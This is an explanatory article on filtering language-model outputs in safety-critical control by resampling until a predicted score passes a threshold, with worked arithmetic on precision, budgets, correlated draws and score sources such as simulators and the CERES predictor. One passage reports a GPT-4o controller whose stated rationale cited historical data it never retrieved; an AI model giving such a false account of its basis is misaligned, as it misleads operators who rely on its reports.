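# Best-of-n querying with score thresholds as a filter for language-model outputs in safety-critical control

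## Language models in control loops and the job of an output filter

Best-of-n querying with a score threshold (the threshold rule) screens a language model's outputs before a machine acts on them. The system samples an output, called a candidate, estimates how well it would perform, and uses it if the estimate reaches a set threshold. Otherwise, the system samples another. A query budget caps the number of attempts. If no candidate reaches the threshold within that budget, the system uses the best one it has seen.

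Engineers have begun to use language models in systems that control robots, vehicles and industrial plants. These models sometimes produce bad commands, and a motor will carry out a command that a person could have read and discarded.

### Controllers, closed loops and constraints

A controller is a device or program that compares what a system is doing with what it should be doing and computes a command to reduce the difference. In *Hybrid Modeling, Sim-to-Real Reinforcement Learning, and Large Language Model Driven Control*, Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025) use a miniature greenhouse, 50 by 50 by 60 centimetres, with a 100-watt heater and a fan. The controller compares the air temperature, measured by a sensor, with a reference temperature, then sets the heater's power and switches the fan on or off. The heater and fan are actuators, the parts that turn a command into a physical effect. The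 sensor then sends the new temperature back to the controller. This is a closed loop because each action changes the state on which the next decision is based. If the controller overheats the greenhouse, the error carries forward because the next step starts at too high a temperature.

Many systems also have states they must not enter. A safety constraint expresses such a limit in a form that a computer can check. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) writes it as an inequality, c(a, s) ≤ 0, where a is the proposed action and s the estimated state, and gives the example of a warehouse robot that drives at 1.2 metres per second, takes 0.25 seconds to react and brakes at 1.6 metres per second squared. The robot covers 0.30 metres before it starts braking and 0.45 metres while braking, so with a margin of 0.2 metres it needs 0.95 metres of free aisle. If a pallet blocks the view and the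 robot can rely on only 0.8 metres, the command fails the check, even if it looked like a sensible move towards the goal. Because the check depends on s, the same command would pass if a stale map showed the aisle as free.

Control is safety-critical when breaking a constraint can injure people or wreck equipment, as in a car but hardly in the greenhouse. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) describes why language models fit badly in such systems. Engineers expect formal guarantees of stability, but a language model responds slowly, can answer the same prompt in different ways, and makes errors that look plausible.

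### Model predictive control

Model predictive control (MPC) is one established way to compute the command. At every step the controller uses a model of the system to predict a short stretch of the future, searches for the sequence of commands with the lowest total cost, executes only the first command, then measures again and starts over. A cost function defines what counts as a good plan. For the greenhouse it adds up, over the predicted steps:

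w_T × (temperature error)² + w_f × (fan use)² + w_h × (heater use)²

Rasheed, Ravik and San set the three weights to 10, 0 and 0 when only accuracy counted, and to 10, 1 and 1 when they also wanted to limit the use of the heater and fan. With the second set, an error of 0.3 °C adds a penalty of 10 × 0.3² = 0.9 per step, while a step of full heating adds 1, so minimising the total can favour leaving a small error uncorrected. In the experiment, the controller heated less with these weights, and at times too little to follow the reference.

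### Where a language model enters

A language model's role in a control loop can range from choosing each action to supervising other controllers. *From Detection to Action* (2026) lists examples across this range, including a model that controlled a building's heating and ventilation about as well as a controller trained by reinforcement learning.

In the most direct arrangement, the language model replaces the controller. Rasheed, Ravik and San (2025), in *Large Language Models for Control*, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to control the physical greenhouse. The prompt gave the current, outside and target temperatures, and the model returned a heater setting between 0 and 1 and a fan command. Some variants could also consult a database of earlier runs or a predictive model of the greenhouse. Without an instruction to save energy, every variant followed the reference temperature. A variant with the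 database and one with a neural-network predictor had the lowest average errors, but access to a predictor did not reliably reduce the error. No variant was best on both accuracy and economy. In Rasheed and colleagues' companion study, conventional MPC had the lowest error of all, although the sensor's uncertainty of ±0.5 °C makes rankings based on small differences doubtful.

*Evaluating LLMs as Interpretable Controllers for Dynamical Systems* (Østensen, Mino Calero and colleagues, 2026) followed up by testing five models on a simulated version of the box for about 360 one-minute steps. Qwen-3 14B, which is small enough to run locally, kept the average error to 0.086 °C. The two smallest models left the fan on and the heater low, so the box stayed several degrees too cold. Direct control can therefore work, at least on a slow and forgiving system, but a model call takes far too long for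 a loop that must react within a millisecond.

A language model can also plan, proposing a sequence of steps for other software to execute. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) asked models for a route from a fault back to normal operation through a diagram of permitted transitions. On 180 randomly generated diagrams, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini always found a valid route within five reprompts. *LLMPC* (2025) proposes sampling several plans and picking the one that minimizes an objective function, which is a form of best-of-n.

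The remaining option is to let the model set parameters for a conventional controller. Du and Chan favour this arrangement, with the language model as a slow supervisor and a fast controller keeping the system stable. The last parameters stay in force until the next successful call. Designers usually add further safeguards. The driving system in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) has the model choose cost weights on an integer scale, and software then rescales them to keep the optimiser stable. In *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025), the prompt supplies every parameter's exact name, valid range and default value. The tracked robot in *Language-Guided Terrain-Adaptive Neural MPC for Autonomous Traversal of Articulated Tracked Robots* (2026) freezes its actuators when an operator's instruction arrives, and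 only then queries the model and applies a guarded update. These measures limit the damage a bad answer can do but don't ensure that the answer is good.

### The running example: seven weights for a robot

*Learning to Probe LLM-Guided Controllers for Hallucinations via Conformally Regularized Prompt Sampling* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, 2026) studies a language model that sets the cost weights in the MPC of a robot that has to reach a target. The prompt specifies the number of state variables and inputs, the time step, how far ahead the controller plans, the largest permitted input and the region in which the robot should stay. It also states the user's priorities. One sample prompt gives reaching the target a weight of 2, early arrival 1.5, low effort 0.5 and smooth motion 0.3.

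The reply must be a single JSON object (a text format that software can parse) with seven finite, nonnegative numbers and nothing else. Each number has a fixed meaning.

| Weight | When it applies | What it penalises |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | every planned step | distance from the target |
| 2 | every planned step | leaving the permitted region |
| 3 | every planned step | control effort |
| 4 | every planned step | abrupt changes of input |
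| 5 | end of the plan | distance from the target |
| 6 | end of the plan | leaving the permitted region |
| 7 | end of the plan | control effort |

A candidate is one such list of seven weights. The MPC replans at every step of a run, always with the same weights. In the hardware tests, on two kinds of small drone and two kinds of legged robot, an external computer ran the language model and the MPC, while each robot's own low-level controller handled balance or gait. After each run, software computes the realised score, a number between 0 and 1 that combines the user's four priorities. Because runs are resource-intensive, Wei and colleagues also built a predictor of that score.

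### How a well-formed answer goes wrong

A program can check the format of the reply almost instantly, but the check rules out very little. A list of seven zeros passes, although it gives every plan the same objective value, so the optimiser does not favour plans that reach the target. A list with zeros only in positions 2 and 6 also passes and may be more dangerous, because it removes the penalty for leaving the permitted region. The controller has no other way to keep the robot inside, since its only hard constraints are the limits on the input.

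Less extreme lists fail too, and a stripped-down case with invented numbers shows how. A robot stands on a line, one metre from its target. Its controller plans a single step u and uses two weights, W for the distance that remains and V for the movement:

minimise W × (1 − u)² + V × u², which gives u = W / (W + V)

With W = 10 and V = 1, the robot moves 0.91 metres, and a second step brings it within a centimetre of the target. With W = 1 and V = 100, it moves one centimetre, covers the same small fraction of the remaining distance at every later step, and is still 67 centimetres from the target after 40 steps. Both pairs of weights are valid, and the optimiser solves both problems correctly.

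Wei and colleagues use the term "control-relevant hallucinations" for invalid replies and for valid replies that lead to poor behaviour. This stretches the usual meaning of hallucination, since a list of weights is neither true nor false, and any fault in it appears only during the run.

Østensen and colleagues tested five models on greenhouse control. One of them, Mistral 7B, kept the average error below 1 °C until they told it to use the heater as little as possible. The error then rose to 6.536 °C, although the software still forced every reply into the required format. The model almost never turned on the heater and tried to regulate the temperature with the fan, which mainly cools. Østensen and colleagues attribute this to a misunderstanding of the physics. The prompt probably contributed, because it ranked minimal heater use first and accuracy second, and leaving the greenhouse cold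 satisfies the first priority. Still, Qwen-3 held the error to 0.098 °C under the same instruction.

In one of the GPT-4o runs that Rasheed and colleagues document, the query for past temperatures failed. The model still returned a heater setting of 0.75 with the fan on, and nothing in that command indicated the failure. Its rationale cited historical data that it had never retrieved.

### What an output filter can do

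An output filter is whatever stands between the model's answer and the actuator and determines what becomes of that answer. It has four possible decisions:

- **Pass.** The answer goes to the controller or actuator unchanged.
- **Correct.** The filter alters the answer, ideally as little as it can. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) reserves the term "safety filter" for this kind.
- **Ask again.** The filter discards the answer and requests another, with the same prompt or with one that explains the fault.
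- **Refuse.** The filter withholds the answer and something else takes over, such as a backup controller, a safe stop or a person.

Refusing requires a fallback that works in the current situation. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that has to interrupt its task while carrying a mug. The robot can set the mug down only if a suitable surface is within reach, and even then the task is unfinished.

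Accounts of runtime safety mostly leave out the option of requesting another output. Or's list of decisions includes authorising, modifying, blocking, falling back and escalating, and *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) has its filter accept, modify or reject. This may be because these accounts grew out of conventional control, where a second request would be pointless because the same input produces the same command. Work on language models does include repeated requests. Vyas and Mercangöz simulate each proposal, check the outcome and prompt the model again after a violation. Once the loop has used up its budget, a conservative backup policy or a human operator takes over.

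Asking the model again is also easier than correcting the seven weights. Software can raise a negative weight to zero, but no simple formula gives the nearest list of weights that makes the robot behave well.

Engineers like to keep the filter separate from the model. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) explains that if the safety argument rests on the filter alone, developers can replace the model without repeating the argument. The paper adds that a widely used certification pattern breaks the conditions under which this holds. A filter can also repeat the planner's mistake if both read the same corrupted camera stream, as *Towards Safe World Models* warns.

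### Sampling and temperature

Repeating a prompt helps only if the answer can change. A language model produces text in small units called tokens. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software randomly draws one according to those probabilities. The model then uses the text so far, including the new token, to compute the next probabilities. In a list of weights, drawing a 9 instead of a 1 as the first digit can make that weight nine times as large and change the numbers that follow.

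A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The model gives each token a raw value z, and the token's probability is proportional to exp(z / T), where T is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens and their raw values differ by 1, the more likely one has a 73 per cent chance at T = 1, 88 per cent at T = 0.5 and 62 per cent at T = 2. At T = 0 the software always takes the most likely token. A related setting, top_p, limits the draw to the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share.

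Vyas and Mercangöz set the temperature to 0 and top_p to 0.1 to make the model's behaviour reproducible. At those settings, a repeated prompt returns nearly the same answer, so their loop has to change the prompt, which it does by adding the checker's feedback. A system that resamples an unchanged prompt needs a temperature above zero. Raising the temperature makes the candidates more varied, but usually more of them are malformed or odd. Changing the temperature doesn't help much if nearly all of a model's answers rest on the same error, for instance about how a fan affects the temperature of a box.

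Every retry also takes time. Du and Chan point out that new parameters cannot arrive faster than the model can produce them, and that the controller uses the old ones until then. In the running example, the robot has not yet started to move, so extra queries only delay its departure. The greenhouse gets a new command every minute, so all the retries for a command have to fit within that minute.

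## The query loop: sample, score, accept or try again

A system that can resample needs a rule for when to stop. Under the threshold rule, the designer supplies a way to compute a predicted score for any candidate, a threshold t and a query budget n. For each input, the system then goes through these steps:

1. Set a counter i to 1 and leave the slot for the best candidate empty.
2. Sample a candidate from the language model.
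3. Compute its predicted score, giving a malformed candidate the lowest possible score.
4. If the score is at least t, use the candidate and stop.
5. If the score is the highest so far, put the candidate in the slot.
6. If i is less than n, add 1 to i and go back to step 2.
7. Otherwise, take the fallback: use the candidate in the slot and record that it did not reach the threshold.

In the running example, step 2 produces a list of seven weights, and step 4 passes it to the MPC before the robot starts to move. Malformed replies count against the budget, because otherwise a model that kept producing them could delay the robot indefinitely. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) uses the same rule in a system where language models write the parameters of a neural network that steers a tractor. Each session allows at most 25 evaluations, and a proposal uses one even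 if software cannot parse it.

Similar loops exist outside robotics. *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025) includes one from SpecFix, a tool that rewrites ambiguous descriptions of programming tasks. SpecFix asks a model for a rewrite, keeps it only if it scores higher than the current description, and stops once the score reaches a threshold. After three attempts (the default), it returns the best description it has, without indicating whether it reached the threshold.

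*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (2026) describes a version of this loop without a language model. Its algorithm computes an upper bound on the risk of each candidate plan and stops when the bound is just below the permitted level or the attempts run out. If no plan qualifies, it returns the one with the lowest bound and a failure flag, so that the rest of the system can distinguish it from an approved plan.

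### Ordinary best-of-n

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) defines best-of-n as sampling n responses independently from the same distribution, scoring them all and returning the one with the highest score. This ordinary version has no threshold, so it always makes n queries and returns a response even if all n are poor.

Wei and colleagues select weights in this way offline, when preparing training examples. Software simulates a complete run with each of several weight lists and keeps the list with the highest realised score. Trying every list is sensible when nobody is waiting for the answer, but when a robot is about to set off, drawing four more candidates after a good first one mostly wastes time.

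Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, tested a stopping rule that learns its threshold as it goes along. On two collections of chatbot prompts, the rule matched the reward of best-of-n with 15 to 35 per cent fewer generations on average. The reward is the score the rule uses to select answers, so the result provides little evidence about whether those answers were good.

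### The arithmetic for one input

Three probabilities describe the loop for a given input. Let a be the chance that a candidate is good, which in the running example could mean that the robot's run would earn a realised score of at least 0.7. A candidate passes if its predicted score reaches the threshold. Let s be the chance that a good candidate passes and f the chance that a bad one does. For now, assume that queries are independent draws with the same a, s and f.

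Take a = 0.7, s = 0.9, f = 0.1 and a budget of n = 5. Out of 100 candidates, 70 are good and 63 of those pass. The other 30 are bad and 3 of them pass. The pass rate is therefore

q = a·s + (1 − a)·f = 0.63 + 0.03 = 0.66

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, build their model of retries on the complement, 1 − q, which is the chance that the check rejects a candidate. The system falls back only if this happens n times in a row:

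(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.34⁵ ≈ 0.0045, or about 0.45 per cent

For the average number of queries, note that the system makes query number k only if the previous k − 1 candidates all failed, which has probability (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹. Adding these probabilities for every k from 1 to n gives a geometric series:

1 + (1 − q) + … + (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − (1 − q)ⁿ) / q ≈ 1.51

Precision is the share of accepted candidates that are good. Of the 66 passing candidates in every 100, 63 are good:

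precision = a·s / q = 0.63 / 0.66 ≈ 95.5 per cent

This last formula does not depend on the budget n. The chance of accepting a good candidate at query k is (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹·a·s, and the chance of accepting a bad one is (1 − q)ᵏ⁻¹·(1 − a)·f. The first factor is the same in both, so the ratio of good to bad is 21 to 1 at every query. The table shows the effect of a larger budget.

| Budget n | Average queries | No candidate passes | System accepts a good one | System accepts a bad one | Precision |
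|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 34.0% | 63.0% | 3.0% | 95.5% |
| 2 | 1.34 | 11.6% | 84.4% | 4.0% | 95.5% |
| 3 | 1.46 | 3.9% | 91.7% | 4.4% | 95.5% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 0.45% | 95.0% | 4.5% | 95.5% |
| 10 | 1.52 | 0.002% | 95.5% | 4.5% | 95.5% |

### Retries and trust

For a fixed input, retries make the system more likely to accept an answer, but a list of weights that passes on the fifth attempt is exactly as likely to be good as one that passes on the first. (This does not hold across a mixture of easy and hard inputs, because the inputs that need many retries tend to be the hard ones.) The filter is still better than using the model's first answer unchecked, which would be bad 30 per cent of the time. But all of the gain in precision comes from the score, so for a fixed input a budget of one attempt gives the same gain as a larger one.

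Writing precision as odds makes it easier to see what would help:

good : bad = a / (1 − a) × s / f = 7/3 × 9 = 21

A better model raises the first factor and a better score raises the second, but extra queries change neither. Halving f to 0.05 doubles the odds to 42 to 1, a precision of 97.7 per cent. Raising a to 0.9 instead gives odds of 81 to 1, a precision of 98.8 per cent.

The table also shows that retrying slightly raises the chance that a bad candidate gets through, from 3 to 4.5 per cent, because the system falls back less often and accepts more. *A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* guards against this sort of accumulation with a union bound, which states that the chance of at least one error in n attempts cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. In the example, that gives a limit of 5 × 0.03 = 15 per cent. This limit is far too pessimistic here,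 since the loop usually stops after one or two queries, but it holds even if the draws are not independent.

Stroebl and colleagues observed the ceiling on precision in programming. They had models attempt tasks from two sets of coding problems, accepted programs that passed the standard tests, and then checked those programs against a much larger set of hidden tests. Accepted programs from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. In many cases, a weaker model could not have matched a single attempt by a stronger one, even with unlimited retries. The models date from 2024 or earlier and are long outdated, but the ceiling follows from the arithmetic, so it also applies to newer models, at a level determined by their a, s and f.

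Ordinary best-of-n can behave differently from taking the first accepted candidate, because it continues sampling after a candidate has passed and selects the highest score. If the score is only pass or fail, all passing candidates tie, and best-of-n picks one of them at random. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) shows that this is equivalent to taking the first one accepted. With a graded score, the result depends on which candidates score highest.

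Suppose, with a, s and f as before, that passing candidates score either 0.8 or 0.9, and that the good ones are split evenly between the two scores. If one in ten of the bad candidates that pass scores 0.9, best-of-5 selects a good candidate in 98.1 per cent of the cases where anything passes. If nine in ten of them score 0.9, the figure drops to 92.9 per cent. The threshold rule gives 95.5 per cent in both cases. The extra queries of best-of-n can therefore make the selected output more trustworthy, but only if the score still separates good from bad among the highest-scoring candidates.

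The selection step is often the bottleneck. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) increased the number of samples per maths problem from 100 to 10,000 for a small Llama model. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among the samples rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. They also tried several methods of picking one answer, using voting or a learned reward model. With the method that gained most, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent.

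### When the draws are not independent

The formulas assume that each query is an independent draw, which is nearly true of plain repeated sampling. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed five sessions in which a model attempted each of 500 maths problems 256 times at a temperature of 0.8. If attempts within a session influenced one another, a problem's success rate should have varied between sessions by more than chance. It hardly did, and the estimated correlation was 0.0007. The assumption fails for other reasons, some of them easy to fix.

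At temperature 0, five queries return almost the same candidate, so if the first fails, the rest do too. The pass rate of 0.66 must then be an average over many inputs, since the candidate for any single input either always passes or never does. The chance that nothing passes stays at 34 per cent however many queries are made, instead of falling to 0.45 per cent as it would with five independent draws. Bay and Yearick prove more generally that if the success rate varies between inputs, putting the average rate into the formula for independent draws overstates the chance of at least one success.

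Sampling at a moderate temperature can still produce little variety. Bay and Yearick measure variety by an effective number of answers, 1 / Σp², where p is the probability of each distinct answer. If one answer has a probability of 0.8 and two others have 0.1 each, the effective number is 1 / 0.66, or about 1.5. In their data, the 256 attempts at a typical problem amounted to about 13 effective answers. Counting distinct answers would overstate the variety from a model that writes cost weights, because two lists of weights can differ in every digit and still make the robot move the same way.

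Many programs store a model's reply and return it when the same prompt comes up again. According to Dai and colleagues, the widely used LangChain framework keeps one reply per prompt. A retry loop behind such a cache gets the same rejected candidate each time and uses up its attempts almost instantly. Rewording the prompt slightly may not help, because some systems use semantic caching, described in *MemBoost* (2026), which also returns stored replies for similar prompts.

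Switching off the cache solves the problem but makes runs harder to reproduce. Dai and colleagues propose storing a growing sequence of replies for each prompt and labelling every use of the model as repeatable or independent. A repeatable request starts again from the first stored reply, while an independent request takes the next unused one. In SpecFix, they made the rewrites independent and the scoring repeatable, so that the same description always gets the same score. They could then replay a run over 100 tasks, which had originally used about 417,000 tokens, without any new model calls. A similar record for a robot would let engineers reconstruct which candidates the loop rejected before a bad run.

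**Several candidates in one reply.** Asking for five candidates in one reply saves calls, but the model then generates each candidate from text that includes the earlier ones. *Shared Autoregressive Context Can Distort Relationships in Synthetic Data* (2026) tests this with simulated survey respondents. When one reply contained ten respondents instead of one, the average error in the correlations between their answers rose from 0.183 to 0.278 for a Qwen model and from 0.187 to 0.415 for a Llama model. The mechanism is the same for cost weights, although they are very different from survey answers.

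Some loops deliberately make each attempt depend on earlier ones by giving the model feedback. After each proposal, the models in the tractor experiment received performance figures, a recording of the worst moment and a table of everything they had proposed so far. The chance *a* then changes from one attempt to the next, so the formulas no longer apply without modification. If the feedback helps, later candidates are better and precision rises with them, which resampling from an unchanged prompt cannot achieve. If it mainly teaches the model what raises the score, *f* rises too.

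**A shared misreading** is the hardest problem to repair. The sample prompt in the running example gives reaching the target a priority of 2 and low effort a priority of 0.5. If a model reads these numbers as ranks, with the smallest marking the most important goal, it will put a heavy weight on control effort in every reply. The exact numbers will vary between candidates, but the robot will barely move with any of them. The draws are still independent, but *a* has dropped to nearly zero for this input, so further queries mostly give bad candidates more chances to pass.

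Another model might read the prompt correctly, but it is a less independent check than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares the answers of 349 models on one leaderboard and 71 on another. Models tended to make errors on the same questions, especially the more accurate models. If someone has noticed the problem, rewriting the prompt so that it cannot be misread is probably better than using another model.

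### One score per candidate

Step 3 requires a score that depends on the seven weights in each candidate, but the predictor that Wei and colleagues built takes only the prompt as input. Every list of weights sampled from an unchanged prompt therefore gets the same predicted score, so either the first well-formed candidate passes or all of them fail. The predictor can still be used to identify prompts that are likely to lead to poor control, which is its intended purpose.

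The loop should score each candidate only once, because some scores vary for the same candidate, for instance when another language model does the rating. If each rating had an independent 10 per cent chance of letting a bad candidate through, allowing three attempts would raise f from 10 to 27 per cent.

Averaging several ratings from the same model is safer than relying on one, but it helps less than the number of ratings suggests, because a model that overlooks a fault once will usually overlook it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that, in one test, ten ratings of an item by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings. For the model with the most strongly correlated ratings, going from ten to twenty raised the effective number of independent ratings from 1.116 to 1.123.

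### Sequential and parallel querying

The loop as written waits for each score before it samples again. The alternative is to request all n candidates at once and use one that passes. If generating a candidate takes 2 seconds and scoring it takes half a second, the sequential loop takes 3.8 seconds on average with the earlier probabilities. In about 12 per cent of cases it needs at least three queries, which take at least 7.5 seconds, and the longest possible wait is 12.5 seconds. With enough hardware to generate and score five candidates in parallel, the wait is about 2.5 seconds every time, or slightly more because the system may have to wait for the slowest.

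The parallel version always generates five candidates, while the sequential one averages 1.5. Its total compute may not be more than three times as high, however, because samples for the same prompt can share the work of processing it. Brown and colleagues therefore count the prompt once and the output once per sample when they estimate compute. They add that large batches also use the hardware more efficiently.

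Suppose a prompt has 1,000 tokens, each reply has 100, and every token takes the same amount of compute. Five parallel replies then use 1,000 + 5 × 100 = 1,500 tokens. A sequential loop that reprocesses the prompt for each query averages 1.51 queries of 1,100 tokens, or about 1,660. If it can reuse the processed prompt, the average falls to about 1,150. With short replies, such as a list of seven weights, compute may depend less on whether the queries are sequential or parallel than on whether the software reuses the prompt.

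Precision is the same either way, as long as the system chooses among the passing candidates at random or in a fixed order. Taking whichever reply finishes first is a little different, because short replies finish early. This hardly matters when each reply is only seven numbers, but a system that samples whole plans would favour short ones. Since the parallel version already has all the scores, it could also take the highest-scoring candidate without more sampling or scoring. That would make it ordinary best-of-n above a threshold, with the risks and benefits of that rule.

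The loop can also query in small batches. Querying two at a time with a budget of six takes 1.13 rounds and 2.3 candidates on average. If scoring requires a ten-second simulation, generating the candidates in parallel saves very little time, and running the simulations in parallel makes more sense. Feedback between attempts requires at least some sequential steps.

With a fixed deadline, the number of queries that are certain to fit matters more than the average. A greenhouse controller with one minute available could make 24 sequential queries at 2.5 seconds each. A vehicle that needs new parameters within three seconds has time for only one, and would have to fall back in 34 per cent of cases. Five parallel queries would reduce that to 0.45 per cent if the draws are independent.

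## Where the score comes from

In the arithmetic for one input, the whole gain in precision came from s and f, the chances that a good candidate and a bad candidate, respectively, pass. Both depend on the score, which can come from a check of the candidate's format, a simulation of what it would do, a prediction learned from earlier runs, an evaluation by another model, or the confidence of the model that produced the candidate.

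Trustworthy scores tend to be hard to get. A review of about 150 verifiers for robots, cited in *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), found that the more credible a judgement is, the less available it tends to be. The table lists sources of scores roughly from the strongest evidence to the weakest. Format checks come first because their results are certain, although they cover very little.

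| Kind of score | What it takes in | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format or constraint check | the candidate, sometimes the estimated state | milliseconds | behaviour over a whole run |
| Simulated rollout | the candidate, a starting state and a model of the machine | at least one complete simulated run | whatever the simulator gets wrong |
| Learned predictor | the prompt, the candidate or both | many runs for training, then almost nothing | cases unlike its training data |
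| Judgement by another model | the candidate's text or a recording of a run | another model call | details absent from the text or recording |
| The model's own confidence | token probabilities or several answers to one prompt | nothing extra, or several more calls | errors the model makes consistently |

### The outcome that the score has to predict

In the running example, the target of the prediction is the realised score that Wei and colleagues compute from each run. It has four attributes, all between 0 and 1:

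- Objective completeness is 1 if the robot reaches the target at any point. Otherwise it is 1 / (1 + m/D), where m is how far outside the target region the robot was at its closest and D sets the scale.
- Arrival time is 1 − (k/N)², where the robot first enters the target at step k of a run of N steps. A robot that never arrives gets 0.
- Control effort is 1 minus the average squared input, as a share of the largest possible value.
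- Control smoothness is 1 minus the average squared change of input between steps, relative to a reference change of a quarter of the maximum input.

The realised score is the average of the four, weighted by the user's priorities. Suppose the robot arrives halfway through the run, which gives 1 − 0.5² = 0.75 for arrival time, and gets 0.9 for effort and 0.8 for smoothness. With the sample prompt's priorities of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3, its score is

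(2 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) / 4.3 ≈ 0.89

A robot that never moves gets 0 for arrival but the maximum score for effort and smoothness. If D equals its starting distance from the target region, its completeness score is 0.5 and its total is 0.42. If the order of the four priorities were reversed, the same robot would score 0.85, so a high score means only that the run suited the stated priorities.

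The formula also omits things that matter for safety. None of the attributes measures time spent outside the permitted region, and a robot that reaches the target and then drives past it still gets full marks for completeness. A filter that predicted this score perfectly would still accept such runs, so a designer who cares about the region needs a separate check for it.

### Format and constraint checks

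A format check needs only the reply. Wei and colleagues give every malformed reply a realised score of 0 without running the robot.

A constraint check also needs an estimate of the state, as in the warehouse example, where the robot's stopping distance had to fit into the free aisle. Such a check suits candidates that are themselves actions. It can't be applied directly to a list of cost weights, because the MPC turns the weights into a different command at every step, and none of those commands exists before the run. The designer can instead check each command as the controller issues it, or simulate the run beforehand.

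Both kinds of check usually return only pass or fail, so all passing candidates tie. They are most useful before a slower score, where they remove hopeless candidates in almost no time. Checks written by a language model deserve more suspicion. As Li and colleagues point out, the same model often writes both the checks and the program under test, so a single misunderstanding can end up in both.

### Simulated rollouts

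A rollout is a complete run of the system with a given candidate. In a simulator, software can apply the formula for the realised score directly, which makes a rollout the closest substitute for the real run. It also takes a lot of computation. The sample task has 40 control steps, and the simulated controller that Wei and colleagues use to search for good weights makes up to five optimisation passes at each step. One candidate can therefore take 200 passes, and five candidates 1,000. One run may also not be enough to judge a candidate. In an illustrative scene from Li and colleagues, a coding agent repairs a robot's grasp and then tests the new version from fifty starting states.

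Conventional simulators calculate the physics. According to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), they simulate soft objects and people poorly, and making their images realistic enough can take months. Google DeepMind researchers instead fine-tuned a video-generation model to predict what a robot's four cameras would show. They compared its predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight control policies, which are learned programs that turn camera images into movements. In familiar scenes, the video model ranked the policies accurately but underestimated their success rates.

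An error like this can be large enough to change a filter's decisions. *PrimeSim* (2026) compares learned simulators with a conventional one on eight policies. Success rates from a fine-tuned public video model had a correlation of 0.91 with those from the conventional simulator, but the video model gave the three best policies 67.0, 69.3 and 66.7 per cent, where the conventional simulator gave them 79, 82 and 85. A threshold of 70 per cent would have rejected all three, and picking the highest score would have missed the best policy. The simulator that the paper proposes ranked all the policies in the right order, with an average error of 2.8 percentage points. These figures don't measure the gap between simulation and real robots, because the reference was another simulator.

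*DreamTrue* (2026) reports errors in the opposite direction. The baseline simulators tended to generate successful endings for failed grasps, which made weak policies look better than they were. Further training to correct this cut the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. Overestimating success is the more dangerous error for a filter because it raises f.

All three tests average over many runs of a policy, but the threshold rule needs a score for a single candidate, so individual errors do not cancel out. Unusual candidates add a further risk. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a controller that visits new states or exploits a flaw in the simulation. An unusual list of cost weights could well produce either kind of controller.

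Even an accurate simulator needs a correct definition of success. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed simulated episodes, about a quarter of which involved a success condition that was missing from the instruction or contradicted it.

### A learned predictor: CERES

A learned predictor replaces the simulation with patterns from earlier runs. It is fast to use, but it needs data from those runs first. In the running example, each run takes a call to the language model, repeated optimisation by the MPC and a full trial in simulation or on a robot. Wei and colleagues developed CERES (conformal entropy-regularized excitation sampling) to learn more from a limited number of runs.

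In their predictor, a pretrained text encoder, followed by one further layer, converts the prompt into a list of numbers called features. An output layer then multiplies each feature φ by a coefficient ω and adds a constant:

predicted score = ω₁φ₁ + ω₂φ₂ + … + constant

Training on earlier prompts and their scores sets the features, the coefficients and the constant. After that, only the coefficients and the constant change. After each new run, software calculates the error ξ (the realised score minus the predicted one) and adds 2ηξφ to each coefficient, where η is a small learning rate and φ is the value of that coefficient's feature. It updates the constant the same way, with φ equal to 1.

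For example, with a single feature of 0.5, a coefficient of 0.4 and a constant of 0.5, the predicted score is 0.7. If the robot scores only 0.4, the error is −0.3. With η = 0.1, the update lowers the coefficient to 0.37 and the constant to 0.44, so the prediction for that prompt falls to 0.625. Predictions for prompts with similar features fall too. Because the features are fixed, the update needs little computation, but two tasks with identical features will always get identical predictions, even if the robot performs very differently on them.

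CERES chooses which prompts to evaluate by weighing two quantities. One is excitation, which is high for prompts whose features earlier runs have covered poorly. In the simplest case, where features have length 1 and point in unrelated directions, excitation is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1 for a direction that nine runs have covered and 1 for a direction that no run has covered.

The other quantity is a penalty for noise. If the predictor is 0.2 too high for a whole family of tasks, more runs can correct it, but they cannot remove erratic variation. To separate the two, CERES takes the 200 most similar prompts with known scores, fits a linear trend to the predictor's errors on them, and subtracts it. The spread of the remaining errors determines the width of an interval around the prediction. CERES then picks the prompt with the highest value of

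excitation − λ × log(interval width)

after rescaling both terms to run from 0 to 1. Wei and colleagues tried λ = 0, 0.1 and 0.5. They prove that, for λ between 0 and 1, the selected prompt has at least a share 1 − λ of the highest excitation available.

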